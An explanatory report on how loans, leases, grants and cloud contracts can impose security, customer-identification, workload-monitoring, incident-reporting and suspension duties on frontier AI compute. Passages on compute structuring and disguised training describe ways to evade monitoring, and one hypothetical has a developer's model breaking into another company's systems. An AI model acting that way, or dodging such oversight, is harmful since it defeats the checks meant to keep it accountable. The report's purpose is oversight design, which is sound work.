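# Conditions in the financing and contracts behind frontier AI computing

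## Who pays for frontier AI computing and how conditions attach to the money

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and companies train and run them on many thousands of specialised chips in purpose-built data centres. Few of the companies involved pay for all of this with their own cash. They borrow, rent, or find a richer company to guarantee their debts, and governments add grants and tax relief. Each arrangement has a contract or other legal terms, which the party supplying the money or capacity can use to set conditions, such as how the operator secures the building or what the customer may run there.

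A contractual condition takes effect when the parties sign, so it can bind a company well before a statute on the same subject exists. But a loan condition reaches fewer companies than a law does, because a company with enough cash, or with another lender willing to leave the condition out, can decline it. By contrast, when New York State paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centres for up to a year from 14 July 2026, the pause applied to builders regardless of who financed them. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (Cleary Gottlieb, 2026) counts the pause among the risks to investors.

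### The chain from chip maker to deployer

A chip maker such as Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI calculation. A landowner supplies the site, and a power supplier provides the electricity. A data-centre owner puts up the building, with its cooling and electrical equipment. A compute provider installs servers in it and sells access to them. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic buys that access to train a model, and a deployer offers the finished model to the public. Money flows from users back towards the chip maker, under a separate contract at each step.

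| Who pays | Who receives | Usual contract | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | Landowner | Purchase or ground lease | A site |
| Data-centre owner or its tenant | Power supplier | Grid connection and power supply agreements | Electricity |
| Compute provider | Data-centre owner | Lease or colocation agreement | Space with power and cooling |
| Compute provider | Chip maker or server maker | Purchase agreement | Chips and servers |
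| Developer | Compute provider | Capacity contract | Computing time |
| Deployer | Developer | Licence or model-access contract | Use of the model |

One company often fills several of these roles. Hyperscalers, the technology companies with the largest data-centre fleets (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), own many of their buildings and run the machines inside, and some also train frontier models. Elsewhere the owner supplies only a "powered shell", a building with electricity, and the tenant brings its own servers. Cleary Gottlieb names TeraWulf, which moved into this business from cryptocurrency mining, as one such owner, and the specialist GPU clouds CoreWeave and Fluidstack as tenants. Anyone drafting a condition needs to know which arrangement applies, because the owner of a powered shell controls the outer doors and the power supply but not the servers.

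The servers also account for most of the cost. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) prices a 200-megawatt training campus at about $8.2 billion. Such a campus draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building accounts for $2.2 billion of the total, power connections for $0.4 billion and computing equipment for $5.6 billion. A bank that lends only against the building therefore finances roughly a quarter of the project.

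OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh judges that they could not support financing on this scale alone. They contract with hyperscalers, whose investment-grade ratings (which indicate low default risk) reassure the lenders. An AI developer in that position depends on other companies' contractual commitments, and each of those companies can ask for something in return.

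### The instruments

Corporate debt is the simplest form of financing. A company borrows in its own name, usually by selling bonds, and the lenders have a claim on the company as a whole. Five hyperscalers sold more than $370.7 billion of bonds in 2026 up to early November, about a fifth of US investment-grade issuance, according to Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. These bonds are poorly suited to conditions about a single building, because they have many scattered holders and the borrower can usually spend the proceeds where it likes.

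A project loan ties the debt to a site. The sponsor sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that owns one project and borrows against it. If the project fails, the lenders can take it but have little or no claim on the sponsor. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* treats this arrangement as central to data-centre finance. Before lending, the lenders examine the main tenant's credit, the expected rent, the builder's record, the power supply and the permits. They already review the lease and the site, so they can add a requirement about how the site operates to that review.

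Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is financed through a special-purpose vehicle that raised $27 billion of debt in October 2025. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the vehicle, and Meta owns 20 percent. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta, the sole tenant, committed to five successive four-year leases running from 2029 to 2049 but may leave at each renewal. Lenders would not normally accept that for debt maturing in 2049, so Meta gave a residual value guarantee: if it leaves and the property sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference. Officials at the Bank for International Settlements, in a note reported by Insurance Journal, call such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations resemble debt but mostly stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

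A company with no lease in the building can also provide a guarantee. TeraWulf issued bonds to build a data centre, Fluidstack agreed to rent it, and Google promised, on certain conditions, to cover Fluidstack's lease obligations in exchange for warrants, which are rights to buy shares. ArentFox Schiff uses the deal to show how a strategic customer's promise supports another company's bonds. In that account, Google's compensation was financial, but a guarantor whose promise makes the borrowing possible could also ask for a say in how the site operates.

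In a chip-backed loan, the lender takes the GPUs as collateral. Chips lose value faster than buildings. Cleary Gottlieb puts their average life at around seven years and notes that some in the industry expect as little as three. To reassure lenders, GPU makers often guarantee the chips' future value. The US Federal Reserve described this practice in its November 2026 stability report, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. Borrowing to buy chips, whatever the collateral, now runs to tens of billions of dollars per deal. Vossos reported in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* that the chip designer Broadcom had begun to raise $60 billion in chip financing to benefit Anthropic and others.

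Besides loans, governments provide financial support through grants and tax relief. A grant is money for a stated purpose that the recipient keeps unless it breaks the terms, in which case a clawback lets the funder recover it. Tax relief reduces the tax a company owes. American states often exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites research by Gargano and Giacoletti which found that such subsidies influence where companies build. Equipment is the largest cost of an AI campus, so an exemption can be worth a great deal, and a state can make it conditional on how the company behaves.

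Finally, a capacity contract commits a customer, such as an AI developer, to buy computing over several years. Many are take-or-pay, so the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. The compute provider can then show the contract to a bank as evidence of future income and borrow against it to fund construction.

### The scale of the borrowing

Debt issued for advanced computing passed $680 billion between January and October 2026, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This count leaves out one large class of private placements, debt that a borrower sells directly to a few investors (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026). Private lenders also keep their terms confidential,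 so nobody outside these deals can say how many already carry conditions on security or use.

The companies' commitments to future payments are larger than their debt. At Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) puts the unstarted leases just below $1 trillion. These figures are maximum amounts, not discounted for payments due years from now, and the Fed cautions against comparing them directly with debt. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

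Despite the size of these sums, not every lender has strong bargaining power. The Fed found that until 2026 the hyperscalers' own cash flow had limited their need to borrow. They can still sell bonds with few conditions. Conditions are a greater burden on companies that cannot, such as a GPU cloud with a weak credit rating, a former cryptocurrency miner with one site, or a developer that needs a guarantor.

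### How a condition works during a loan

In an invented example, Larch Bank agrees to lend $500 million to Hillside, a special-purpose vehicle that is building one data centre. Hillside has leased the whole building to Quill, an AI developer, which will install its own servers and train its models there. Hillside will repay the loan from Quill's rent. If someone stole Quill's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, the theft could ruin Quill and leave the building without a paying tenant. Larch therefore wants an independent firm to audit the data centre's security every year.

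Larch can start with a condition precedent, something that Hillside must do before the bank pays out. Banks release construction loans in instalments as the work advances, so Larch could ask for a review of the security design before the first payment and an audit of the finished building before the last. If Hillside does not meet a condition, it has usually broken no promise, but Larch keeps its money. This is the easiest kind of condition to enforce because Larch only has to withhold payment, which it can no longer do once it has paid the last instalment.

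The bank needs a covenant to cover the years that follow. Hillside promises to commission an audit each year until it has repaid the loan, to send Larch the report within 30 days and to repair serious weaknesses within 90. Real loans to the parent companies of data-centre projects already contain similar covenants. ArentFox Schiff lists typical protections, including regular reports to the lender, reserve accounts, financial tests, limits on paying cash out to the owners, and the lender's approval of material changes to key project contracts. All of these protect repayment and none refers to security, but a bank that already collects quarterly accounts can also collect an audit report.

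Suppose Hillside skips an audit. It has breached the covenant, but Larch cannot demand its money back until there is an event of default, a failure that the loan agreement lists as serious enough to allow the bank to use its remedies. Agreements commonly give the borrower a grace period to fix a breach, and Hillside might have 60 days. If it has not fixed the breach by then, Larch may charge a higher interest rate, refuse to lend any instalment it has not yet paid out, demand full repayment, or enforce its security by taking over Hillside's shares or the building.

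Hillside knows that demanding full repayment over a late audit would be drastic. Larch would risk being left with a half-billion-dollar building and a tenant that wants to leave. A bank in that position will probably grant more time, so a drafter who wants the audit to happen has to add a smaller penalty that the bank would be willing to use.

### The same duty in a lease, a grant and a cloud contract

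In a lease, the landlord can require the tenant to admit an auditor and hand over security records. If Quill refused, Hillside could claim damages or, if the lease allows, end it. Ending the lease would cut off the rent that repays the loan, so Hillside has the same reason as the bank to hold back. The lease can also require Hillside to prove to Quill that the fences, locks and building controls are sound.

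Under a grant, the recipient owes the duty to a public funder. If a state agency gave Hillside $40 million towards a substation, the agency could withhold each instalment until it received a satisfactory audit report, and claw back what it had already paid if the audits stopped. The agency would lose no rent or interest by enforcing these terms, so it could do so at less cost than Larch could. But its leverage over Hillside would last only as long as the grant agreement allowed clawback.

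If Hillside owns and runs the servers and sells Quill computing time, Hillside is a compute provider and a cloud contract applies. Quill might ask for an annual audit report on Hillside's systems and the right to end the contract if the auditor finds serious faults. Hillside might require Quill to control its own staff's access to the machines, and suspend the account if Quill does not. Suspension can take effect within hours, much faster than a bank can recover a loan.

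### Why the duty stops short of the tenant

In the original example, Hillside has promised Larch an audit of the data centre. A contract generally binds only the parties who sign it, and Quill did not sign the loan. Quill holds the server halls under its lease and owns everything in them, so it can refuse to let the auditor in, and it has good reason to keep strangers away from its models. Hillside has no power to overrule Quill, so a refusal would put Hillside in breach of its promise without putting Quill in breach of anything, even though the audit was meant to protect Quill's weights.

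The audit could also fail less visibly. If the covenant does not define what the audit must cover, the auditor could inspect only what Hillside controls, find the gates, cameras and backup generators in order, and issue a clean report. Hillside would then have complied even though nobody had inspected the machines that hold the weights.

A flow-down clause closes this gap. In the loan agreement, Hillside agrees to include a matching duty in its lease, under which Quill must admit the auditor to the server halls, show its access records and repair serious faults by a set date. If Quill refuses, Hillside can enforce the lease, and Larch can enforce the loan agreement against Hillside. Larch may also ask Quill to sign a short separate agreement with the bank, so that the duty does not depend on a landlord reluctant to act against its only tenant.

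The order of signing makes this harder. A data-centre loan usually depends on the income from the lease, so the owner often signs a tenant before a lender. By the time Larch asks for an audit, Quill may already have a signed lease without an audit clause, and it can refuse to amend the lease or charge for the change. Larch's best chance to get the clause is before it pays out any of the loan, when it can make an amended lease a condition precedent. Its right to approve later changes to key contracts would then stop Hillside and Quill from dropping the clause without its consent.

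Whether Quill would agree depends on how badly it needs the building. Cleary Gottlieb reports an argument that owners whose sites already have power now have more bargaining strength than hyperscaler tenants, and that confidentiality terms many considered onerous have been replaced by more balanced ones. An owner in that position could probably obtain a right to inspect, but an owner with an unfinished site and only one interested tenant might lose that tenant by asking.

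More parties require more clauses. Meta is the sole tenant at Hyperion, so one clause in its lease would place the duty on the company that controls the campus. TeraWulf's bondholders would need TeraWulf to put the duty into Fluidstack's lease, along with a clause requiring Fluidstack to repeat it in its contracts with the customers who rent the chips. Without that second clause, the audit could cover Fluidstack's staff and systems but place no duty on the developer whose model runs on those systems.

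## Choosing obligations a compute provider can carry out

Hillside could not deliver the audit it had promised Larch because Quill controlled the server halls. A compute provider may likewise sign a promise about security or use that only the developer renting its machines has the information or access to keep. Anyone drafting such a duty should therefore establish what the provider can observe, what it must take from the developer on trust, and what it can physically do.

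Much of the later work on this subject builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, as they already use banks to detect money laundering. The paper describes four roles for a provider. As a securer, the provider protects the site, hardware and network. As a record keeper, it keeps data on who used how much computing. As a verifier, it checks who its customers are and what kind of work they run. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers that break the rules.

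These were proposals for regulation, not for loan terms. Their main example was US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report very large training runs and was in force from October 2023 until January 2025. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that American cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share customer information with the government. A lender or public funder that wants such checks in the United States therefore has to write them into a contract.

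Providers already hold much of the necessary data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them and read several companies' privacy policies. For billing, providers record the number and type of chips each customer rents and for how long. They monitor power consumption and network traffic to keep the equipment working, and some also monitor how busy each chip is. They do not normally inspect a customer's code, training data or model weights. A customer can give false identity details, and can disguise how its software behaves if it accepts some loss of performance, but it can hardly alter the billing data.

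### Protecting model weights

Providers and customers share security work. According to Heim and colleagues, the provider guards the premises, updates the hardware's built-in software, disposes of old equipment, keeps customers' workloads apart and runs the firewalls. The customer decides which of its staff can reach the model and protects the data its software produces. A provider can fulfill promises about locks, guards, entry logs and firewalls on its own, but it has to trust the customer to manage passwords properly and keep stray copies of the weights off employees' laptops.

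The provider can also measure the data leaving its site. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a limit or an alarm on large outbound transfers could slow a thief down. The developer would have to tell the provider which transfers to expect, because it has legitimate reasons to move weights, such as sending them to the data centres that serve its users.

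Drafters who want a ready-made security standard often turn to the five levels that the research organisation RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND defined each level by the most capable attacker the protections should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
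| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable state organisations in their top-priority operations |

A data-centre owner cannot meet any of these levels alone, because an attacker may not need to enter the building. An amateur who guesses a Quill engineer's password, for example, bypasses Hillside's guards. Heim and colleagues judge that a security-conscious provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, roughly level 2, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Level 3 adds insiders, including the developer's own employees, whom the owner neither hires nor vets.

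A covenant requiring Hillside to "maintain Security Level 3" could therefore put Hillside in breach because of Quill's mistakes. Larch would do better to list the physical and network measures that Hillside controls, have Hillside pass the rest to Quill through a flow-down clause, and ask one auditor to assess both sets against the same level.

### Identifying the customer

The best-known scheme for this duty comes from *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Know-your-customer rules require banks to identify their customers. Egan and Heim would place a similar duty on compute providers for customers whose computing use passes a threshold, set at about the amount developers had used to train the leading models of the day.

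The provider would collect the customer's registration documents, tax number and list of directors. It would identify the beneficial owners, meaning people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and check these details against government registries. It would also ask what the computing is for and whether the customer plans to sublet any of it. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government, such as those that are on a US export blacklist, cannot explain their funding or want far more computing than today's leading models need. It would keep records of the customers it accepted and those it refused.

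Orders at this scale are worth tens of millions of dollars and go through a sales team, so the provider usually meets the customer before any chips start running. For customers whose use grows gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

The provider has more trouble finding out who is behind a shell company, or whether a customer's stated purpose is true. Heim and colleagues point to the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report. These checks are expensive, but providers would need few of them because few customers rent computing on this scale. Subletting also makes customers harder to identify. TeraWulf can identify Fluidstack, but only Fluidstack can identify the companies that rent its chips, so the duty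 to identify customers needs a flow-down clause too.

Legislation may eventually require some of this. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), a bill in Congress called RASA would extend American export controls to the remote use of computing. If the Commerce Department then issued rules, cloud providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed. A long-term loan agreement can allow for this by requiring the borrower to carry out the identity checks listed in the contract and any others the law later requires.

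### Keeping records of large workloads

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has used from four numbers: the chips rented, each chip's maximum speed, the time, and utilisation, the share of the maximum speed that the chips actually achieve. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Suppose Quill rents 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent utilisation:

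100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills, but it has to measure or assume the utilisation. At 30 percent utilisation, Quill would cross the threshold after 39 days. The estimate depends just as much on the assumed chip speed. Heim and colleagues give 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation as an example of reaching 10²⁶ operations, but at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶. Chips also calculate faster with less precise numbers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large models that way. A clause should therefore state the speed and utilisation to use when the provider has no measurements.

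Quill's total computing for the month is an upper limit on what any single project used, since Quill might have trained ten small models or spent the month answering users' questions. A provider can record all computing above a set amount, but to record every large training run it would have to know what the machines were doing.

A threshold that each provider applies separately is also easy to avoid. Quill could rent 50,000 chips from each of two providers and train one model across both for the same 29 days. Each provider would count 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold, and neither would have to record anything. Quill could also rent 100,000 chips from one provider for two weeks, then move the partly trained weights to another and continue training there. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to keep each below the reporting limit.

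Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track the rate of computing as well as the total. That would catch a customer who moves from one provider to the next, because 100,000 chips are conspicuous however briefly the customer rents them. A drafter can set the rate by asking how long a developer would be willing to wait. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) assume at most 18 months, because the field keeps advancing. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 18 months takes about 5,300 of the chips in this example, so a provider could record every customer with at least that many. Quill could still go unrecorded by renting 5,000 chips from each of ten providers, and it would finish in 58 days.

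To detect that, someone has to combine the providers' records. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible if fewer than ten companies can host frontier training and each one identifies its customers and reports large workloads to the others or to a central body, perhaps under coded identifiers. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. They suggest a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. A lender can require its own borrower to contribute to a shared register but cannot make other providers join.

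Splitting is also becoming technically easier. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections within one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training, but the paper warns that large runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

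A funder can misjudge risk even with a complete count of computing operations. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that scored substantially higher on science and mathematics tests after a small amount of additional training. Using the same amount of computing for more of the original kind of training would have barely raised the scores. A funder that ties safety duties to a threshold number of operations should therefore be able to revise that threshold during the loan.

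### Telling training from other work

Research suggests that providers can often identify training without reading a customer's code. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips produce automatically, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work, and built a classifier that distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. They also disguised training in 20 different ways. The classifier still detected most disguises that were new to it, but its detection rate fell below 90 percent for five of the 20.

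A provider can read these figures from a server it manages. An operator hiding its own training could falsify them, so an outside inspector may prefer a physical measurement. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded the power draw of an Nvidia H200 with an external probe and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The method does not depend on the operator's software, but someone has to fit the probe. Gargiulo tested one chip at a time, and Rahman and Tajdari tested no more than eight together, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

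False alarms are a serious objection to making such monitoring a contractual duty. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified 3.06 percent of other work as training. At the reported rates, a provider that checked 1,000 legitimate jobs and ten hidden training runs would flag about 31 of the legitimate jobs and probably all ten hidden runs, so about three in four alarms would be false.

A whole-building meter gives even less certain results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detection methods on modelled power traces. All five non-training loads scored as training, including ordinary inference with requests arriving in regular pulses. Two of the methods also missed about half the traces of a less synchronised form of training. The owner of a powered shell, who may have only the building's meter, should not promise to detect training.

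A provider that manages the servers can reduce false alarms in several ways. It can check only the few customers with enough chips to train a frontier model. It can also require a higher probability before raising an alarm, as Rahman and Tajdari expect commercial providers to do, although it will then miss more hidden runs. Heim and colleagues propose that customers declare what they are running, so that the provider only has to check whether its measurements match the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) develops this idea by comparing the electric current a chip draws with the work its user has declared.

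A person still needs to look into the result of any of these measures. The clause should require the provider to respond to an alarm by asking the customer for an explanation within a fixed time. Suspending a customer or reporting it to a government based on one reading could expose the provider to a damages claim, and a provider that fears such claims has good reason to set the alarm threshold too high to ever be reached.

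### Reporting incidents

A provider can detect a break-in at its own site, an intrusion into its network or an unusual flow of data out of a customer's account. It can preserve the logs and notify a funder within hours. But unless the developer or a victim tells it, the provider cannot tell whether one of the developer's employees has copied the weights or whether a model has done something its developer did not intend.

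The developer therefore needs a reporting duty too, and its own discovery should not be the only trigger. Suppose one of Quill's models broke into another company's systems, and the victim announced the attack four days before Quill worked out that its model was responsible. If the duty began only when Quill identified its model as the cause, Quill would not have to notify anyone during those four days.

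A workable clause would require the provider to report events it can detect, along with any credible complaint that an attack came from its machines. The flow-down clause would require the developer to report the theft of weights and any unauthorised action by its models. Either company can keep its first notice short and say that the cause is unknown. If the contract requires a full explanation at once, both companies have a reason to delay calling an event an incident.

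### Requiring proof that a model was evaluated

A funder may want evidence that someone tested a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The provider can withhold additional chips until the developer supplies a certificate, and can check with the evaluator that the certificate is genuine. But the provider has to trust the developer's claim that the evaluator tested the same model that now runs on the provider's machines. Heim and colleagues found that providers could not verify this without direct access to the customer's code or data.

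Confidential computing may eventually help. Some chips, including the H100, can run software in a sealed area that the provider cannot read, and can produce a signed statement about what ran there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a customer could use this to prove a specific fact about its work, such as that a particular set of weights had undergone a particular test, without showing anyone the code. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. For now, a provider should promise to obtain and check the certificate, and the developer should promise that it is true.

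Developers also object that this monitoring endangers their secrets. Google and Microsoft, for example, sell computing to AI developers and build their own AI products, so a developer may be handing information to a competitor. Defenders of monitoring reply that it mostly uses billing and performance data that the provider already holds. That answers the worry about code and weights, but the number of chips a developer rents, and when, can still reveal its plans.

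A contract can narrow the exposure further by restricting the records to named compliance staff. It can also require the provider to tell the funder only that a customer has crossed a threshold, and to share the details only if a dispute arises. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A funder should not ask the provider to read customers' code or data. Providers generally promise not to do so without permission or legal compulsion, and Egan and Heim note that some sell services designed to make such access technically impossible.

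### Suspending service

Suspension is the duty a provider controls most directly. The provider can close an account, stop a particular job, reduce the number of chips available or refuse to supply more. Egan and Heim regard this as an advantage over hardware export controls, because a provider can end remote access at any time, while a country cannot recall a chip it has shipped.

A provider usually cannot switch off one dangerous model and leave the customer's other models running, because it does not know which is which. Closing the whole account may interrupt hospitals or businesses that depend on a harmless service. It also does not remove copies of the weights stored elsewhere, so a developer with a second provider could soon be running the same model again.

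The provider is also badly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, and it loses income by suspending a large customer. The clause should therefore tie suspension to something easy to establish, such as a missing evaluation certificate, an unanswered request for an explanation or a regulator's order. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes three possible security regimes for AI developers, all of which combine some form of suspension with corrective action plans that give a company a chance to fix the problem. A provider needs a matching right to suspend service in its customer contract, often in the acceptable use policy, or suspending will breach that contract.

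### Managed cloud, bare machines and a developer's own data centre

How much of this a provider can promise depends on who controls the software on the servers.

| | Managed cloud | Bare machines rented whole | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the servers' software | Provider runs the management layer, customer runs its own programs | Customer | Developer |
| What an independent party can observe | Chip hours, network traffic, power and often each chip's activity | Chip hours, network traffic and power | Only what the developer shows it or an inspector measures |
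| How it can stop the work | Close the account or stop a job | Cut the network or power | No independent provider to do it |

In a managed cloud, the provider installs a layer of software between the customer and the machine. Through that layer, it can read the chips' activity and stop one job without affecting the others. It can therefore realistically accept all the duties described here, relying on the developer's certificates for what it cannot observe.

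A customer that rents bare machines installs all the software itself. Heim and colleagues point out that the provider still controls the network and knows how many machines it has rented out. It can keep identity and usage records and cut a customer off. To check what the chips are doing, it would need either the customer's permission to read data from them or external meters, and the contract should secure one of these before the customer starts using the machines.

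A developer that owns its data centre has no separate provider to check on it. Its lender needs no flow-down clause to reach the servers, because the borrower controls them. But the borrower would also be reporting on itself, and Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower schemes for this case. Rahman and Tajdari add that chip readings from such an owner are reliable only if the hardware prevents it from altering them. A lender that cannot obtain such hardware should ask for the right to send in its own inspector and install its own meters, and should make both conditions precedent while it still has money to withhold.

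## Using public land and public loans

An inspector can enter a developer's own data centre only if a contract allows it. Where the government owns the land, the lease can grant that access. The United States government owns many sites that suit data centres. Several are former nuclear weapons plants that already have heavy power lines, water and fibre-optic cable. The government also lends to companies that build power stations, transmission lines and factories. Since 2025, two administrations have offered federal land for AI data centres but have disagreed about what a tenant should promise in return.

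### The lease duties in Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. He directed the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites, if possible, where a private company could build and run a frontier AI data centre by the end of 2027. The lease duties are in section 4(h) of the order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025).

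The tenant would have to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security that covered all property at the site, expressly including model weights. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards. The Defense Secretary also had to issue regulations, with penalties, to protect computing hardware on Defense Department sites. The Energy Secretary would impose much the same rules on Energy Department sites as far as the law allowed.

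Any company that owned or operated a frontier data centre on federal land would also sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department. Under it, the AI Safety Institute would work with the company to evaluate models for national-security and other significant risks. The duty covered any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site. But the order set no standard for models to meet and did not make their release depend on the results. It also placed the duty on the data centre's owner or operator, so the Commerce Department would have needed a flow-down clause to extend it to a developer that was only a tenant.

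The tenant would pay every cost of the project, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines, the eventual removal of the buildings and a market rent, so the land was not a subsidy. According to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agencies would choose sites with access to high-capacity power lines and assign staff to process permits quickly. Because the government was mainly offering speed, a company that already had a private site with power and permits would have had little reason to accept the other terms.

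Under the power requirement, the tenant had to have bought enough new clean generation to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour by the time it was running. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. A solar farm could generate that much between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., but the data centre would still need clean power for the 1,200 megawatt-hours it uses at night. Its owner would have to store the daytime surplus in batteries or buy from a source that runs at night, such as a nuclear or geothermal plant.

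The duty to share computing was much looser. Tenants had to develop plans to offer startups and small firms, on nondiscriminatory terms, any capacity not dedicated to frontier training. The order set no minimum, so a tenant that devoted the whole site to frontier training would have had nothing to share.

Other terms required tenants to report their investors, exclude people the government considered security risks, and give the government access to their models for national-security work at market rates or better. Developers that ran their own data centres also had to buy a share of their advanced chips from American factories or plan how to start doing so.

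The two secretaries had to include these terms only as far as their legal authority allowed and the public interest or national defence required, so a secretary who thought a term unwise could have left it out. No Energy Department tenant agreed to any of the terms. *NNSA Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects at Savannah River* (Department of Energy, 2025) shows that the department asked for general comments on 16 sites in April 2025 and first invited applications in September, when the order was no longer in force.

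### What Oak Ridge asked for instead

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, which aimed to speed up permits for data centres and supporting equipment. A project could qualify for help through its size alone, for example with $500 million of committed capital spending or more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load. The order also directed the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative, which could include loans, guarantees and grants. It continued the policy of opening federal land but did not replace Biden's list of lease duties, so each agency had to write its own terms.

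The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) invited companies to propose data centres, power plants or both on about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and set out detailed terms for the land. Part of it is next to a national laboratory, and part is on the site of a wartime uranium plant.

The most detailed terms concern foreign ties. A bidder had to be an American company under majority American ownership and control, and neither it nor any partner could be on certain federal blacklists, including the export-control Entity List. Each participant had to disclose its foreign connections and report relevant changes within 15 business days. The department would keep reviewing these connections throughout the lease. If it found a risk, it could require a company or person to leave the project, or end the lease if nothing else would reduce the risk enough. The tenant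 could not appeal the department's decisions in these reviews.

An appendix of clauses that the department might add to the final agreement goes further. The tenant would have to give advance notice of various dealings with a "foreign country of concern", a legal category that includes China. These include new debts, investments by funds whose leaders have ties to such a country, and internet-connected equipment from one. The tenant would also have to report every change to its board. A private lender could adapt this list, because a company's lawyers or purchasing staff can recognise each of these events.

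Each bidder had to propose a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The department would refine the plan with the winner using existing standards, review security throughout the lease and require changes if it found new risks. Its staff could enter the property at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency. Tenants could use the land only for purposes the lease allowed, and not in ways that endangered health, safety or the security of the site.

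| | Executive Order 14141 | Oak Ridge request |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ties | Report investors and exclude those the government considers a risk | American bidders only, with disclosure and review throughout the lease |
| Security | Standards chosen by the government, expressly covering model weights | A plan negotiated with each tenant |
| Model evaluation | Memorandum with the Commerce Department | None |
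| Costs | Tenant pays all costs and a market rent | Tenant pays for the project and restores the land, and bidders propose the rent |
| Power | New clean power, matched hourly | New generation of any type, on site or through a regional partner |
| Spare computing | A plan to serve startups and small firms | Bidders may offer computing to the department |

The lease requirements, the instructions to bidders and the appendix of clauses do not mention evaluating AI models or protecting their weights. The department could still have asked for some protection of weights, since stealing them is a cyber risk that a security plan could address. Requiring tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would have been harder under the same wording, because that danger is not confined to the site.

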